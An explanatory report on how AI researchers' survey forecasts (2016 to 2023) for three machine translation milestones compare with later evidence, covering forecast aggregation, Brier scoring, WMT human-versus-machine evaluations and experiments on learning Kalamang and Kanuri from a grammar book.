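# AI researchers' forecasts for machine translation, 2016 to 2023, and how they turned out

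## What did the surveys ask about translation, and what did researchers predict?

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked AI researchers when machines would gain each of a long list of abilities, three of which involved translation. The series is called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, or ESPAI. Researchers in 2016 thought it as likely as not that AI would translate as well as a bilingual person with no training in translation by about 2024, and that it would learn to translate a new language from subtitled films by 2026.

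### Who answered

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first survey with three academic colleagues and reported the results in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016.

The second survey ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022 and had 738 respondents from the same two conferences. The third, in October 2023, added four publication venues and had 2,778 respondents. These figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, published in a journal in October 2025. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 15% of the people with working email addresses took part that year, for a reward of $50.

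Each translation forecast comes from far fewer people than these totals suggest, because each respondent got only four milestones, picked at random from a list of 32 (39 in 2023). In 2016, 35 to 42 people answered each translation question, compared with roughly 250 for each task in 2023. Because the milestones were assigned at random, a robotics specialist was as likely to get a translation question as someone who worked on language. The answers therefore reflect the views of machine learning researchers in general, few of whom can have been experts on translation.

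### What they had to forecast

The full questions appear in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

The Rosetta milestone is the hardest of the translation milestones. AI must translate a text in a newly discovered language into English "as well as a team of human ...", using only "a single other document in both languages". The task is modelled on the Rosetta Stone, whose parallel Greek and Egyptian texts let scholars read hieroglyphs. Respondents had to assume that the language is difficult and that every word of the new text occurs somewhere in the bilingual document. The system still has to work out the grammar and which sense of a word applies in each place.

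The subtitles milestone requires AI to translate speech in a new language "given only unlimited films with subtitles in the ...". The AI may also learn from ordinary training data for other languages, including parallel text, which is the same content in two languages, matched sentence by sentence. It is not entirely clear from the wording which language the actors are speaking. The milestone also sets no standard of quality, while the other two each specify a human to match.

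To meet the bilingual milestone, AI has to translate about as well as a human who is "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation". It has to do this "for most types of text, and for most popular languages", including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic.

Grace and colleagues asked respondents when AI would match an amateur at translation, but their paper described the forecast as if it were about a higher standard. The abstract listed translation, "by 2024", among the activities in which AI would outperform humans, and the caption of the main timeline describes every milestone on it as expert or professional performance.

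All three questions depend on the definition of "feasible". A task counts as feasible once any of the "best resourced labs" could, in under a year, build a system that does it, whether or not any lab would want to. A working system therefore proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it isn't, particularly when no company has a commercial reason to attempt it. The organisers kept the definition and the wording of the three translation questions unchanged through 2023.

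### From single answers to a forecast

The organisers asked about dates in two ways, and each respondent saw only one. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents gave the number of years until a milestone had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The methods section of the 2017 paper has 25 years instead of 20, but the question as AI Impacts printed it has 20.)

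In all three surveys, people asked about fixed years tended to give later forecasts than people given the other framing, although someone with settled beliefs would answer both consistently. The gap can be large. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents put a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at every task 34 years away in the fixed-years framing and 17 years away in the other. Nobody knows which framing gives the more accurate forecast, so the organisers combined the two with equal weight.

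The combination takes two steps. Each respondent has supplied three points, each a time t and a probability p. The organisers fit a gamma distribution to them, a curve F(t) that starts at zero, climbs towards one and has two adjustable parameters, one for its shape and one for its scale. They pick the parameters that make the sum of the squared gaps, (F(t) − p)², as small as possible over the three points. Then they average the curves of all n respondents, year by year:

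aggregate(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The aggregate 50% point is when this averaged curve reaches 50%. It can differ considerably from the median answer. For example, three respondents might put their own 50% points at 5, 20 and 40 years. The first might be 95% sure that the milestone will have arrived by year 16, the second 40% and the third 15%. These average 50%, so the aggregate forecast is 16 years, although the median answer is 20. Something similar probably happened with the Rosetta milestone, where the median answer was 20 years in both framings and the aggregate was 16.6.

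In December 2024, Tom Adamczewski re-examined the method, as applied to forecasts of human-level AI, in AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* He rated the effect of replacing the gamma curve with more flexible ones as minimal. He rated the effect of taking the median of the curves instead of their mean as high, but had very low confidence that it would be an improvement.

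### The forecasts

The table brings together the 2016 answers, the 2022 medians and what is public from 2023.

| | Rosetta | Subtitles | Bilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, number of respondents | 35 | 38 | 42 |
| 2016, median years until a 10% / 50% / 90% chance | 10 / 20 / 50 | 5 / 10 / 15 | 3 / 7 / 15 |
| 2016, median chance within 10 / 20 / 50 years | 20% / 50% / 95% | 30% / 50% / 90% | 50% / 65% / 94.5% |
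| 2016, aggregate 50% point | 16.6 years (about 2033) | 10 years (2026) | 8 years (2024) |
| 2022, median date for a 50% chance | 2032 | 2028 | 2027 |
| 2023, aggregate 50% point | by 2033 | by 2033 | by 2033 |

The 2022 dates come from *Through a Glass Darkly*, a June 2023 magazine article by the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander. The last row is vague because the organisers plotted the 2023 milestone dates without printing the numbers. However, the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists the six tasks whose 50% point was more than ten years away. None is a translation task, so the 50% points for all three translation milestones were in 2033 or sooner. On the chart, the bilingual milestone comes first, then subtitles, then Rosetta, as in the earlier surveys.

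The framing effect differs by milestone. For Rosetta it nearly disappears, and the small remaining difference is the reverse of the usual pattern. Respondents who named years put a 10% chance at ten years, while those who named probabilities gave 20% for the same date. For subtitles the effect is large and in the usual direction. Respondents who named years reached 50% at ten years and 90% at fifteen, while those who named probabilities gave only 30% at ten years and did not reach 90% until year fifty. For the bilingual milestone, the two groups roughly agreed on when the chance would reach 50% (seven years against ten) but disagreed about later dates. Those who named years were 90% sure by 2031, while those who named probabilities were only 65% sure by 2036.

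For mid-2026, ten years after the 2016 survey, the median forecast for subtitles was 50% in one group of researchers and 30% in the other, so anyone checking the forecast's accuracy has to choose which group to use. Each median comes from about twenty people.

### How the dates moved

Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 surveys and noticed that many of the predicted dates had moved later. He took his 2016 dates from the fixed-probabilities medians, which were 2036 for the Rosetta task, 2026 for the subtitles task and 2023 for the bilingual task. In the 2022 survey, the Rosetta date was four years earlier, the subtitles date two years later and the bilingual date four years later.

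Alexander's explanation starts from Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to put it about thirty years away. He suggested that people without a worked-out model of progress may choose a delay that sounds right: a few years for something easy, five to ten for something of medium difficulty, and decades for something hard. The surveys were six years apart, so every predicted date should slip by six years if people choose the same delay each time, and stay the same if their forecasts are perfectly stable. The median slip over the 32 milestones was three years, which Alexander read as halfway between the two.

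His idea fits the translation milestones poorly. If respondents had given the same number of years until each milestone as before, the 2022 dates would have been 2042, 2032 and 2029. All three dates were earlier than that. Rosetta's was a decade earlier, because respondents put it ten years away instead of twenty.

The two slips also have a more ordinary explanation. Forecasters who give a milestone some chance of arriving early should move their date back when it doesn't. The 2016 medians for the bilingual milestone were 3, 7 and 15 years, and joining them with straight lines gives a 40% chance of arrival by year six. If the milestone has still not arrived by then, the new even-odds date is when the original curve reaches 70%, halfway between 40% and 100%. That happens in year eleven, 2027, which is the date the 2022 respondents gave. The same calculation for subtitles gives about 2027,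 and the respondents said 2028. For Rosetta it gives about 2038, later than the respondents' answer, so they had become more optimistic than the passage of time can explain.

This arithmetic is rough because it treats a set of medians as one person's beliefs and assumes that the 2022 respondents thought AI had not yet reached the milestones. Still, it shows that a change in the predicted date is not necessarily a sign of careless guessing. The two surveys also reached mostly different people. By Alexander's count, only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had taken part in 2016.

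Alexander had better evidence on other questions. In 2019 a poker program had beaten top professionals, including a World Series champion, yet the 2022 respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. According to the judges he cites, ChatGPT met five of the milestones about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years. Many of them evidently did not check what existing systems could do before answering. That is a reason to be wary of the 2022 bilingual date in particular, because translation software was already widely used.

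Between 2022 and 2023 the forecast times got shorter instead, though only the change for subtitles was statistically significant. Grace and colleagues compared the two years' answers in the fixed-probabilities framing with Yuen's test, which compares averages after trimming the most extreme answers. The time to a 50% chance fell by 2.70 years for subtitles (confidence interval 0.77 to 4.63, p = 0.007), 2.69 years for the bilingual milestone (−2.25 to 7.62, p = 0.26) and 2.52 years for Rosetta (−0.66 to 5.70, p = 0.11).

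The three drops are almost the same size, and the subtitles estimate differs only in being more precise, so the results aren't evidence that researchers changed their minds about subtitles and not about the other two tasks. On the chart that combines both framings, Rosetta has the largest drop, followed by bilingual and then subtitles.

Even the significant result is weaker than it looks. It is one of 39 comparisons, about two of which would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Also, if the milestone rows measure predicted time remaining, as the organisers say their test for human-level AI does, then fourteen months of each drop is just the time that passed between the surveys, and without those months the interval for subtitles would include zero.

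There was a fourth survey in 2024, but its results do not appear to be public yet, so the 2023 translation forecasts are still the most recent. Katja Grace said on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results should be out soon, in a reply to AlexChalk's Effective Altruism Forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025).

### A first attempt at scoring

Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, graded the 2016 forecasts on all 32 milestones. He used only the fixed-probabilities medians, because in early 2023 the earliest fixed-years date was still three years away.

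He compared the probabilities respondents had given for 5.5 years after the survey with what labs had publicly achieved by February 2023, about 6.5 years after it. He allowed the extra year because a "feasible" milestone could still be up to a year from completion. By his count, AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones, while the respondents had expected about nine. He marked all three translation milestones as not reached, though that is disputable for the bilingual one.

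Respondents had not given a probability for 5.5 years, so Levermore rounded down to the last probability whose date had passed, and used 10% where none had. For the bilingual milestone, 5.5 years falls between the 10% date (year 3) and the 50% date (year 7), so the forecast counts as 10%. The subtitles milestone also counts as 10%, because only its 10% date (year 5) had passed. The Rosetta milestone would not reach 10% until year 10, so its forecast is rounded up to 10%.

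He then calculated a Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. The respondents scored 0.21. Levermore moved all their dates earlier or later by a factor of 1.2 or 1.5, and every resulting score was worse, from 0.24 to 0.29. Shuffling the forecasts among the milestones at random gave 0.31, so the respondents seem to have had some idea of which abilities would come first.

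The translation milestones show how much such a score can depend on a single verdict. A 10% forecast adds (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 to the total if the event does not happen and (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if it does. If Levermore had judged the bilingual milestone reached and changed nothing else, the total would have risen by 0.80 and the average over 32 milestones by 0.80/32 = 0.025, from 0.21 to about 0.235. A forecaster who says 50% every time scores 0.25, so this one debatable verdict would have erased more than half of the respondents' lead.

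Much of that sensitivity comes from the rounding. Interpolating linearly between years 3 and 7 gives a bilingual forecast of 35% for 5.5 years. At 35%, the score is 0.12 if the milestone was missed and 0.42 if it was met, so changing the verdict moves the average by only 0.009. Levermore warned that rounding down is unfair to the respondents overall, but given his verdict, it helped them on the bilingual milestone.

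## Can AI translate as well as a bilingual person who is not a translator?

AI can now translate as well as a bilingual person who is not a translator, and it probably could by 2023. In a large human evaluation in 2025, machine translations scored higher than those of professional translators in most of the languages tested, including Czech and Chinese. Professional quality is a higher standard than the one in the survey.

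A bilingual person with no training in translation usually gets the meaning across, but often in stiff or overly literal wording. The AI has to match that standard only for most types of text and most popular languages, so it could fail at poetry, patents or Icelandic and still pass. Czech, Chinese and Arabic, which the survey lists as difficult languages, matter most here.

### How machine translation works

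Until 2016, most translation software, including Google's, pieced sentences together from tables of short phrases and their likely translations. In September 2016, three months after the first survey closed, Google began to replace its phrase-based system with neural machine translation. This method uses one neural network, trained on a large amount of text paired with its translations, to produce the whole translation.

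The first part of the network, the encoder, splits the source text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and adjusts that vector to reflect the surrounding words. "Bank" therefore gets a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan".

The decoder then writes the translation one token at a time. Before each new token, a step called attention gives every source token a score s for its relevance to what comes next, and converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

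aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

The decoder receives the weighted sum of the source vectors, a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ, where hᵢ is the vector of token i. Suppose the decoder is translating "The bank of the river was steep" into German and has reached the first noun. The weights might be 0.6 for "bank", 0.3 for "river" and 0.1 for everything else. That mixture makes *Ufer* (the side of a river) much more probable than *Bank* (a financial bank).

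The decoder uses this sum and the words already written to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a likely token and repeats the process until it reaches an end marker. During training, the network is shown a source sentence with its correct translation and is adjusted to make each correct next token more probable.

General-purpose LLMs have since taken over from dedicated translation systems. An LLM usually has no separate encoder. It processes the source text and the request to translate it as a single sequence, then continues that sequence with the translation. Attention works in much the same way, but links each token to all the earlier ones, including the instructions. The bigger change is in the training data. A classic system learns mainly from parallel text, while an LLM learns mostly from ordinary writing in many languages, which contains far more idioms,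 facts and styles. An LLM can also process a whole article at once, while older systems usually handled one sentence at a time.

By the 2025 contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where teams translate the same unseen texts, all but one of the outside entries used an LLM, sometimes alongside an encoder and decoder (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Most teams trained an existing model further, and eight only wrote prompts for one.

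### The dispute over human parity

In March 2018 a Microsoft team led by Hany Hassan announced that its system had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese into English. Bilingual raters had scored its sentences about as highly as those of professional translators.

Two groups re-examined the claim that year. Samuel Läubli and colleagues found that professional translators preferred the human translation more strongly when they compared whole documents instead of single sentences. Readers of a whole document can spot mistakes that don't show in a single sentence, such as a name that changes halfway through. Antonio Toral and colleagues noticed that half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, and the evidence for parity was weaker when they looked only at sentences first written in Chinese.

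*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) supported Toral with a larger study, in which professional translators marked every error in a translation and its severity. They could tell human translations from machine ones, and the gap in quality was still large. WMT's ratings from crowd workers and researchers agreed poorly with theirs. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) lists the resulting scores for ten of the 2020 entries in each language pair, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25. From Chinese into English, the two human translations scored 3.43 and 3.62 and the best machine translation scored 5.03. From English into German, the best human translation scored 0.75 and the best machine translation scored 2.02.

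In 2020, Martin Popel and colleagues reported that their English-to-Czech system, CUBBITT, preserved the meaning of news articles better than a professional translation agency had, although raters found its Czech less fluent.

All of these studies compared machines with professional translators. An untrained bilingual would presumably have made more errors, so the machines of 2020 may have met the survey's standard for news in some languages. There is no good way to check, because nobody scored untrained bilinguals on the same scale.

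### Machines against professionals in 2025 and 2026

Machines overtook professional translators in many languages soon after LLMs arrived. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that human translations finished in the top group in 7 of 11 language pairs. At WMT in 2025, they did so in 6 of 15, although the languages were different and the texts harder.

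The organisers of WMT 2025 chose harder texts because machines had become too good at the usual ones. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that all 22 systems they tried scored between 87 and 95 out of 100 on one standard Chinese-to-English test when graded automatically. The organisers gathered opinion pieces, social media threads, automatic transcripts of online videos and amateur fiction. They used a program that predicts translation difficulty to select the hardest news, social media and speech passages. Professional agencies supplied the human translations.

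Bilingual annotators, many of them professional translators, then marked the errors in each passage as minor or major and gave the passage a score from 0 to 100. The table shows the averages for the 13 language pairs that had both a human translation and scores of this kind.

| Language pair | Professionals | Best machine | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | +12.9 |
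| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | +7.9 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | +6.3 |
| English to Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | +5.5 |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | +4.2 |
| English to Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | +3.0 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 90.1 | 92.9 | +2.8 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | +2.3 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | +0.2 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | −1.5 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | −3.4 |
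| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | −4.3 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | −9.9 |

In two more pairs, which were scored on a different scale, professionals beat every machine from Japanese into Chinese and tied with two machines from English into Korean. Across all 15 pairs, machines were ahead in nine, level in one and behind in five, two of which involve languages with very few speakers. The result doesn't depend much on choosing the best machine separately for each pair, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro alone outscored the professionals in nine of the 13 pairs in the table.

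Some of these margins are not very reliable. Two LLM judges also gave the Russian human translation the lowest marks of all the human translations they assessed, so it was probably poor. A single annotator scored all the Czech output. The 39 annotators for Chinese agreed only weakly with one another (a correlation of 0.23). Kocmi and colleagues also warn that the agencies' work had not gone through the editing that a published book or a sworn translation gets. Still, ten machines had higher average scores than the professionals in Chinese, and three did in Czech, so the ranking is unlikely to be due to chance.

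The results for Arabic are less clear, because the organisers asked for the Egyptian dialect. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came within 1.5 points of the professionals, while Gemini scored 60.6 and several other systems scored less than 5. The annotators penalised Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety common in news and books, which many systems tended to write. Someone who had asked only for Arabic might have been satisfied with it.

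The automatic metrics did not detect this problem. They ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system built on a Chinese LLM, first for Egyptian Arabic, but the annotators gave its translations 3.2 out of 100. Its developers had trained it to score well on similar metrics.

The 2026 results look more favourable to humans. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) analyses the scores that human annotators gave to that year's WMT translations in 16 language pairs. Human translation from scratch had the highest average of 44 entries. However, only six pairs included human translations, and none of those were into Czech, Chinese or Arabic. Three of the six were English into Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, where professionals had already won in 2025. Kanojia and colleagues call the overall ranking descriptive only, because annotators scored different systems on different texts.

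A better comparison uses their own entry, a set of machine translations picked from several models, as a common reference point. Professionals working from scratch beat it by 5.7 points on the same passages. The six strongest machines beat it by about 5.3 points, averaged across the six human-translated pairs and weighted by number of passages. The two groups are roughly level, although the two comparisons don't use identical passages. If every document counts equally, the professionals' lead over the entry grows to 11.3 points and the machines' lead to 8.8, which puts the professionals ahead. That method gives speech about two thirds of the weight, which suggests that the remaining human advantage is largely in translating speech in videos.

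Automatic judges' rankings again differed from people's. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), Kim, Park and Kim report that their automatic judge ranked human translation from scratch thirteenth on average, while human translation by post-editing (correcting a draft) came first. They deferred to the official evaluation on whether the low rank was deserved, and the annotators put translation from scratch at the top.

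The ranking also depends on what the judges value. When *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) scored several qualities separately, machines beat the human reference translation on accuracy, but different judging methods produced different winners. For the bilingual milestone, accuracy probably matters more than polish, since an unskilled translator's work would have little polish.

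### Fiction, idiom and long documents

Fiction was the easiest material at WMT in 2025. The top system's score for literary text was 96.1 in Czech and 98.3 in Chinese, against 89.9 and 87.7 for news. Kocmi and colleagues call this surprising and offer two explanations. They had too few stories to select the difficult ones, and annotators who look for errors may give full marks to a correct translation that has lost the author's voice. The English fiction was also a single amateur story, so the result is weak evidence about literary novels. A bilingual person with no translation training would probably lose much of the author's voice too.

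In a closer study of Serbian, a machine translation researcher with experience in human translation re-examined 40 documents for good phrasing as well as errors. The researcher marked passages that departed from the English wording but kept its meaning and sounded completely natural. These made up about 4.2% of the words in the professional translation, 3.5% in Gemini's and 1% or less in GPT-4.1's. GemTrans, a mid-ranked system that also made many grammatical errors, had the highest share, 5.7%. Gemini still had fewer errors than the professionals and a higher overall score. One person's judgement of one language is weak evidence, but it suggests that the best systems no longer translate idioms word for word.

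The same researcher found serious faults in the official Serbian annotations, including obvious errors that nobody had marked and correct passages marked as wrong. Gemini still ranked above the human translation in the new scores.

The best systems can now translate long texts. The organisers asked each LLM to translate whole documents and fell back on single paragraphs when it failed or lost the paragraph breaks. GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the material as whole documents, Gemini 95%, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 57% and a small Llama model 27%. In specialised tests at the same event, systems were still weak at handling non-standard writing, technical terms and grammatical gender. These weaknesses would matter for a professional service, but they don't stop a system from handling "most types of text" as well as an amateur.

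### Untrained and junior translators

None of the WMT evaluations included bilingual people who aren't translators, the group the survey describes. A machine that beats professional translators should also beat these people on average, so the answer for Czech and Chinese is yes as of 2025. The evaluations don't show when machines first overtook untrained bilinguals.

The closest evidence comes from *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024), in which Jianhao Yan and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with junior, medium-level and senior translators. The comparison covered news, technology and biomedical texts in both directions between Chinese and English, Russian and English, and Chinese and Hindi. GPT-4 made about as many errors in total as the junior translators and more than the senior ones. It also tended to translate too literally.

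Junior translators should do better than people who are merely fluent if their training and practice help at all, so GPT-4 would have met the survey's standard in these languages. This inference could fail for technical texts, where a bilingual chemist might translate better than a junior translator who knows no chemistry. The study did not include Czech or Arabic.

### The disagreement in 2023

In the online discussion of Levermore's scoring, a commenter questioned the verdict on the bilingual milestone. Another participant called him Scott, and he was almost certainly Scott Alexander. He had judged from a few quick tests of ChatGPT that AI had reached the milestone, and he asked for the evidence against that.

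Levermore admitted that his evidence was anecdotal. He had asked three friends, two who were fluent in two languages but unskilled at translation and one who had taken a university course in it. All three thought they translated web pages better than AI did. He also pointed out that *Le Monde* had journalists edit the AI-assisted translations in its English edition, and that an organisation he knew still paid untrained bilingual students to translate between English and Chinese. Another participant found that AI usually translated between English and Italian better than they could, but struggled with idioms.

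The students are the most relevant example because they fit the survey's description. Their employer used AI to help them rather than replace them, which suggests that they still added something, although Levermore conceded that business might be slow to adapt. The newspaper example is too strict a test, since *Le Monde* needs publishable English. People are also poor judges of their own work, and nobody on either side had done a blind comparison of an untrained person's translation with a machine's.

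When Alexander published his own table of results that June, he marked the milestone as not reached. He didn't explain the choice.

Both men were judging a technology that was still improving. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, two weeks after Levermore's post, but had finished training it in August 2022. Levermore acknowledged that labs might have made private progress that he could not count. If GPT-4 translated well enough, the milestone was already feasible when he marked it as missed.

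### When AI reached the milestone

The best-supported date for AI matching an untrained bilingual person is 2023, when GPT-4 became available and performed at about the level of junior translators. That date applies directly to Chinese. AI probably reached the same standard in Czech around then or earlier, given CUBBITT's results on news, and by 2025 machines had clearly passed professionals in both languages. Of the languages named, Arabic has the weakest evidence. GPT-4.1 was close to professional level in the Egyptian dialect in 2025, so it very likely matched an untrained bilingual person, but no test shows when AI first did so.

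GPT-4 could handle news, technology and biomedical texts in 2023, but the WMT results for social media, fiction and transcribed speech date from 2025. The milestone therefore dates to 2025 if it requires measurements across most kinds of text, or to 2023 if the comparison with junior translators is enough to infer it. The survey's definition of "feasible" moves either date earlier. The milestone most likely became feasible in 2022 or 2023, and a date later than 2025 is hard to defend.

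## Can AI translate a newly discovered language from a single bilingual text?

Nobody has shown that AI can do this as well as a team of experts, or run a test that would settle the question. In the closest experiments, LLMs had to learn Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia, from materials in the prompt. By 2024 one model could translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. The Rosetta milestone requires translation into English, where the published results are weaker.

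### Why Kalamang became the test case

A fair test needs a language that the model has never seen, and LLMs have probably seen some of most languages that appear on the web. Kalamang suits this test because it has almost no text online and only about 130 speakers, most of them on one small island off the coast of New Guinea. *True Zero-shot MT*, a newsletter article by Sebastian Ruder, gives further reasons for choosing it. Kalamang isn't closely related to any widely spoken language, so a model can't rely on similarities to translate it. It also uses the Latin alphabet, and its speakers gave permission to use their data.

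Kalamang has a 500-page grammar, published in 2022 by the linguist Eline Visser. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer, Visser and three colleagues built a test around it called "Machine Translation from One Book" (MTOB). They supplied the grammar, a bilingual word list and a set of sentence pairs (375, according to *Cartridges*, 2025). The model has to translate new sentences using whatever part of this material fits in its prompt. This is in-context learning, so the model's weights don't change.

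The model has to infer meanings by comparing sentences. Suppose the prompt contains *bal se sorat koraru*, translated as "the dog has bitten the fish". From that pair alone, the model can't tell whether *bal* means "dog" or "fish". If *bal* appears in other sentences about dogs but never in others about fish, the model can infer that it means "dog". The same attention step that links "bank" to "river" in ordinary translation can link a word in the new sentence to its earlier appearances in the prompt.

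To provide a human comparison, Tanzer learned Kalamang himself. He read the grammar for more than ten hours, then translated the test sentences over several weeks, looking things up in the sentence pairs and on the internet.

The team scored the results with chrF, which compares short runs of characters, usually one to six long, with those in a reference translation:

chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

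P is the share of the translation's character runs that also occur in the reference, and R is the share of the reference's runs that occur in the translation. A translation with P = 0.6 and R = 0.5 scores about 52. The measure is crude because a correct translation in different words loses points.

Tanzer scored 57.0 translating into Kalamang and 51.6 translating into English. The best model scores in 2023 were 45.8 and 44.7, respectively, and Anthropic's Claude 2 was the strongest model overall.

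### Google's experiment

The models of 2023 could not take in the whole grammar at once. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, announced in February 2024, accepted up to a million tokens, enough for the whole grammar, the word list and the sentence pairs. In *Our next-generation model*, Pichai and Hassabis wrote that the model learned to translate English into Kalamang "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content".

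*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 59.1 in that direction, against Tanzer's 57.0. This is best treated as a draw, because it takes a gap of about three chrF points for 90% of people to agree that one system is better than another.

SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Gemini had reached a human learner's level in translating between English and Kalamang in both directions, but Google's announcement claimed this only for translation into Kalamang. In the human ratings in Google's technical report, the model also scored close to the learner when translating into Kalamang, but clearly below him when translating into English.

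Those ratings came from the human learner, who was not fluent and was also grading his own translations. He could have favoured his own work, and he would have missed any mistake that the book had not taught him to notice. Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation in Gemini 1.5* quotes a sceptic who asked whether any of the language's 200 or so speakers had given an opinion.

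### Examples against explanations

Gemini had a linguist's account of how Kalamang works, which a bilingual text would not contain. Aycock, Stap and colleagues measured how much that account helped in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024). They split the grammar book into its translated examples and its explanations, gave each part separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Pro, and tested it on 100 sentences. They used chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts matching words and word pairs, so their scores can't be compared with those above.

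| Material in the prompt | Share of the test's Kalamang words it contains | Score into English | Score into Kalamang |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| Explanations only | 35% | 27.5 | 22.6 |
| Examples, with the linguist's word-by-word notes | 41% | 34.7 | 30.8 |
| Whole book | 46% | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Plain sentence pairs taken from the book | 46% | 33.1 | 26.6 |
| Plain pairs, word list and 400 more pairs | 75% | 46.6 | 40.7 |
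| Whole book, word list and 400 more pairs | 72% | 46.1 | 43.7 |

The book's explanations added nothing to its examples for translation into English. The whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone for translation into Kalamang, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to the extra words it contains. Across all their prompts, scores correlated strongly with the share of the test's vocabulary that the prompt covered (0.92 into Kalamang and 0.93 into English). Examples with their notes, set out more tidily, came within 0.7 points of the whole book. The researchers found a similar pattern in Nepali and Guarani, where the examples alone matched or beat the whole book in most tests.

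They also trained NLLB, a small translation model from Meta, on the sentence pairs alone, which took about an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. It scored 28.6 into English, where Gemini did better with the same pairs. A conventional system could therefore learn most of what Gemini learned from a 500-page grammar by training on about 1,200 sentence pairs.

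The plain sentence pairs are the closest published match to the Rosetta milestone, because they amount to a bilingual document with no commentary. The book's examples also include a linguist's notes, which divide the words of each sentence into parts and label their functions. Removing those notes lowered the score for translation into English only slightly, from 34.7 to 33.1.

At a score in the thirties, translations often get the subject right and the details wrong. One test sentence is *Ma kaleuna ning*, "He has a kidney-disease." With no material, Gemini produced "You are very kind", which is fluent but unrelated. With the explanations alone it wrote "He/She is not going", and with the whole book "He/She is not sick", the opposite of the correct meaning. With the annotated examples it wrote "He is sick", which is correct but omits the kidney. *Ma* covers both "he" and "she", so "He/She"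 is not really an error, but it still lowers the score when the reference has "He".

Longer sentences give more room for this kind of loss. In one, a speaker describes planing wood and then chopping a boat's keel with a tool called a *panggut*. The examples led Gemini to translate this as "After planing, I again cut the keel." It got the order of events and the part of the boat right but left out the tool. When the researchers put the same test sentences into Dutch, German, French and Spanish, Gemini scored far higher than its best result for Kalamang, so the sentences themselves are not hard to translate.

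### Later models and other languages

Larger models benefit more from the examples. In 2025, Shaw and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the Kalamang materials and measured how well it translated from English. It scored 56.7 with the examples but not the explanations, and 58.2 with both. Both scores are level with the human learner's 57.0, given a margin of error of about three points.

Progress in translation into English looks slower. Meta's *Llama 4* page reports that Maverick, the larger of two models released in 2025, scored 46.7 with the whole book and 46.4 with half of it. The higher score is only two points above the best model of 2023 and about five below Tanzer. Maverick did better at translating into Kalamang with half the book (54.0) than with all of it (50.8), so a longer prompt does not always help.

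Shaw and colleagues also ran the only comparison here with a trained linguist. They used Kanuri, which has nearly ten million speakers in Central Africa but few digital resources. They scanned a 1981 grammar that had never been digitised, so GPT-4.1 is very unlikely to have trained on it. The linguist, who had no significant knowledge of Kanuri, translated 102 English sentences with the grammar and a dictionary. GPT-4.1 translated the same sentences with the dictionary and the grammar's examples.

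The linguist and GPT-4.1 did about equally badly, scoring 19.3 and 19.2 on chrF. Native speakers then translated the results back into English, and a judge compared them with sentences that a native speaker had translated in both directions. On a scale where 100 means the judge could not tell the difference in accuracy, GPT-4.1 got 29 and the linguist 27. Some translations lost the meaning entirely. For example, one AI translation of a warning to keep away from people who shout in public came back as "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed."

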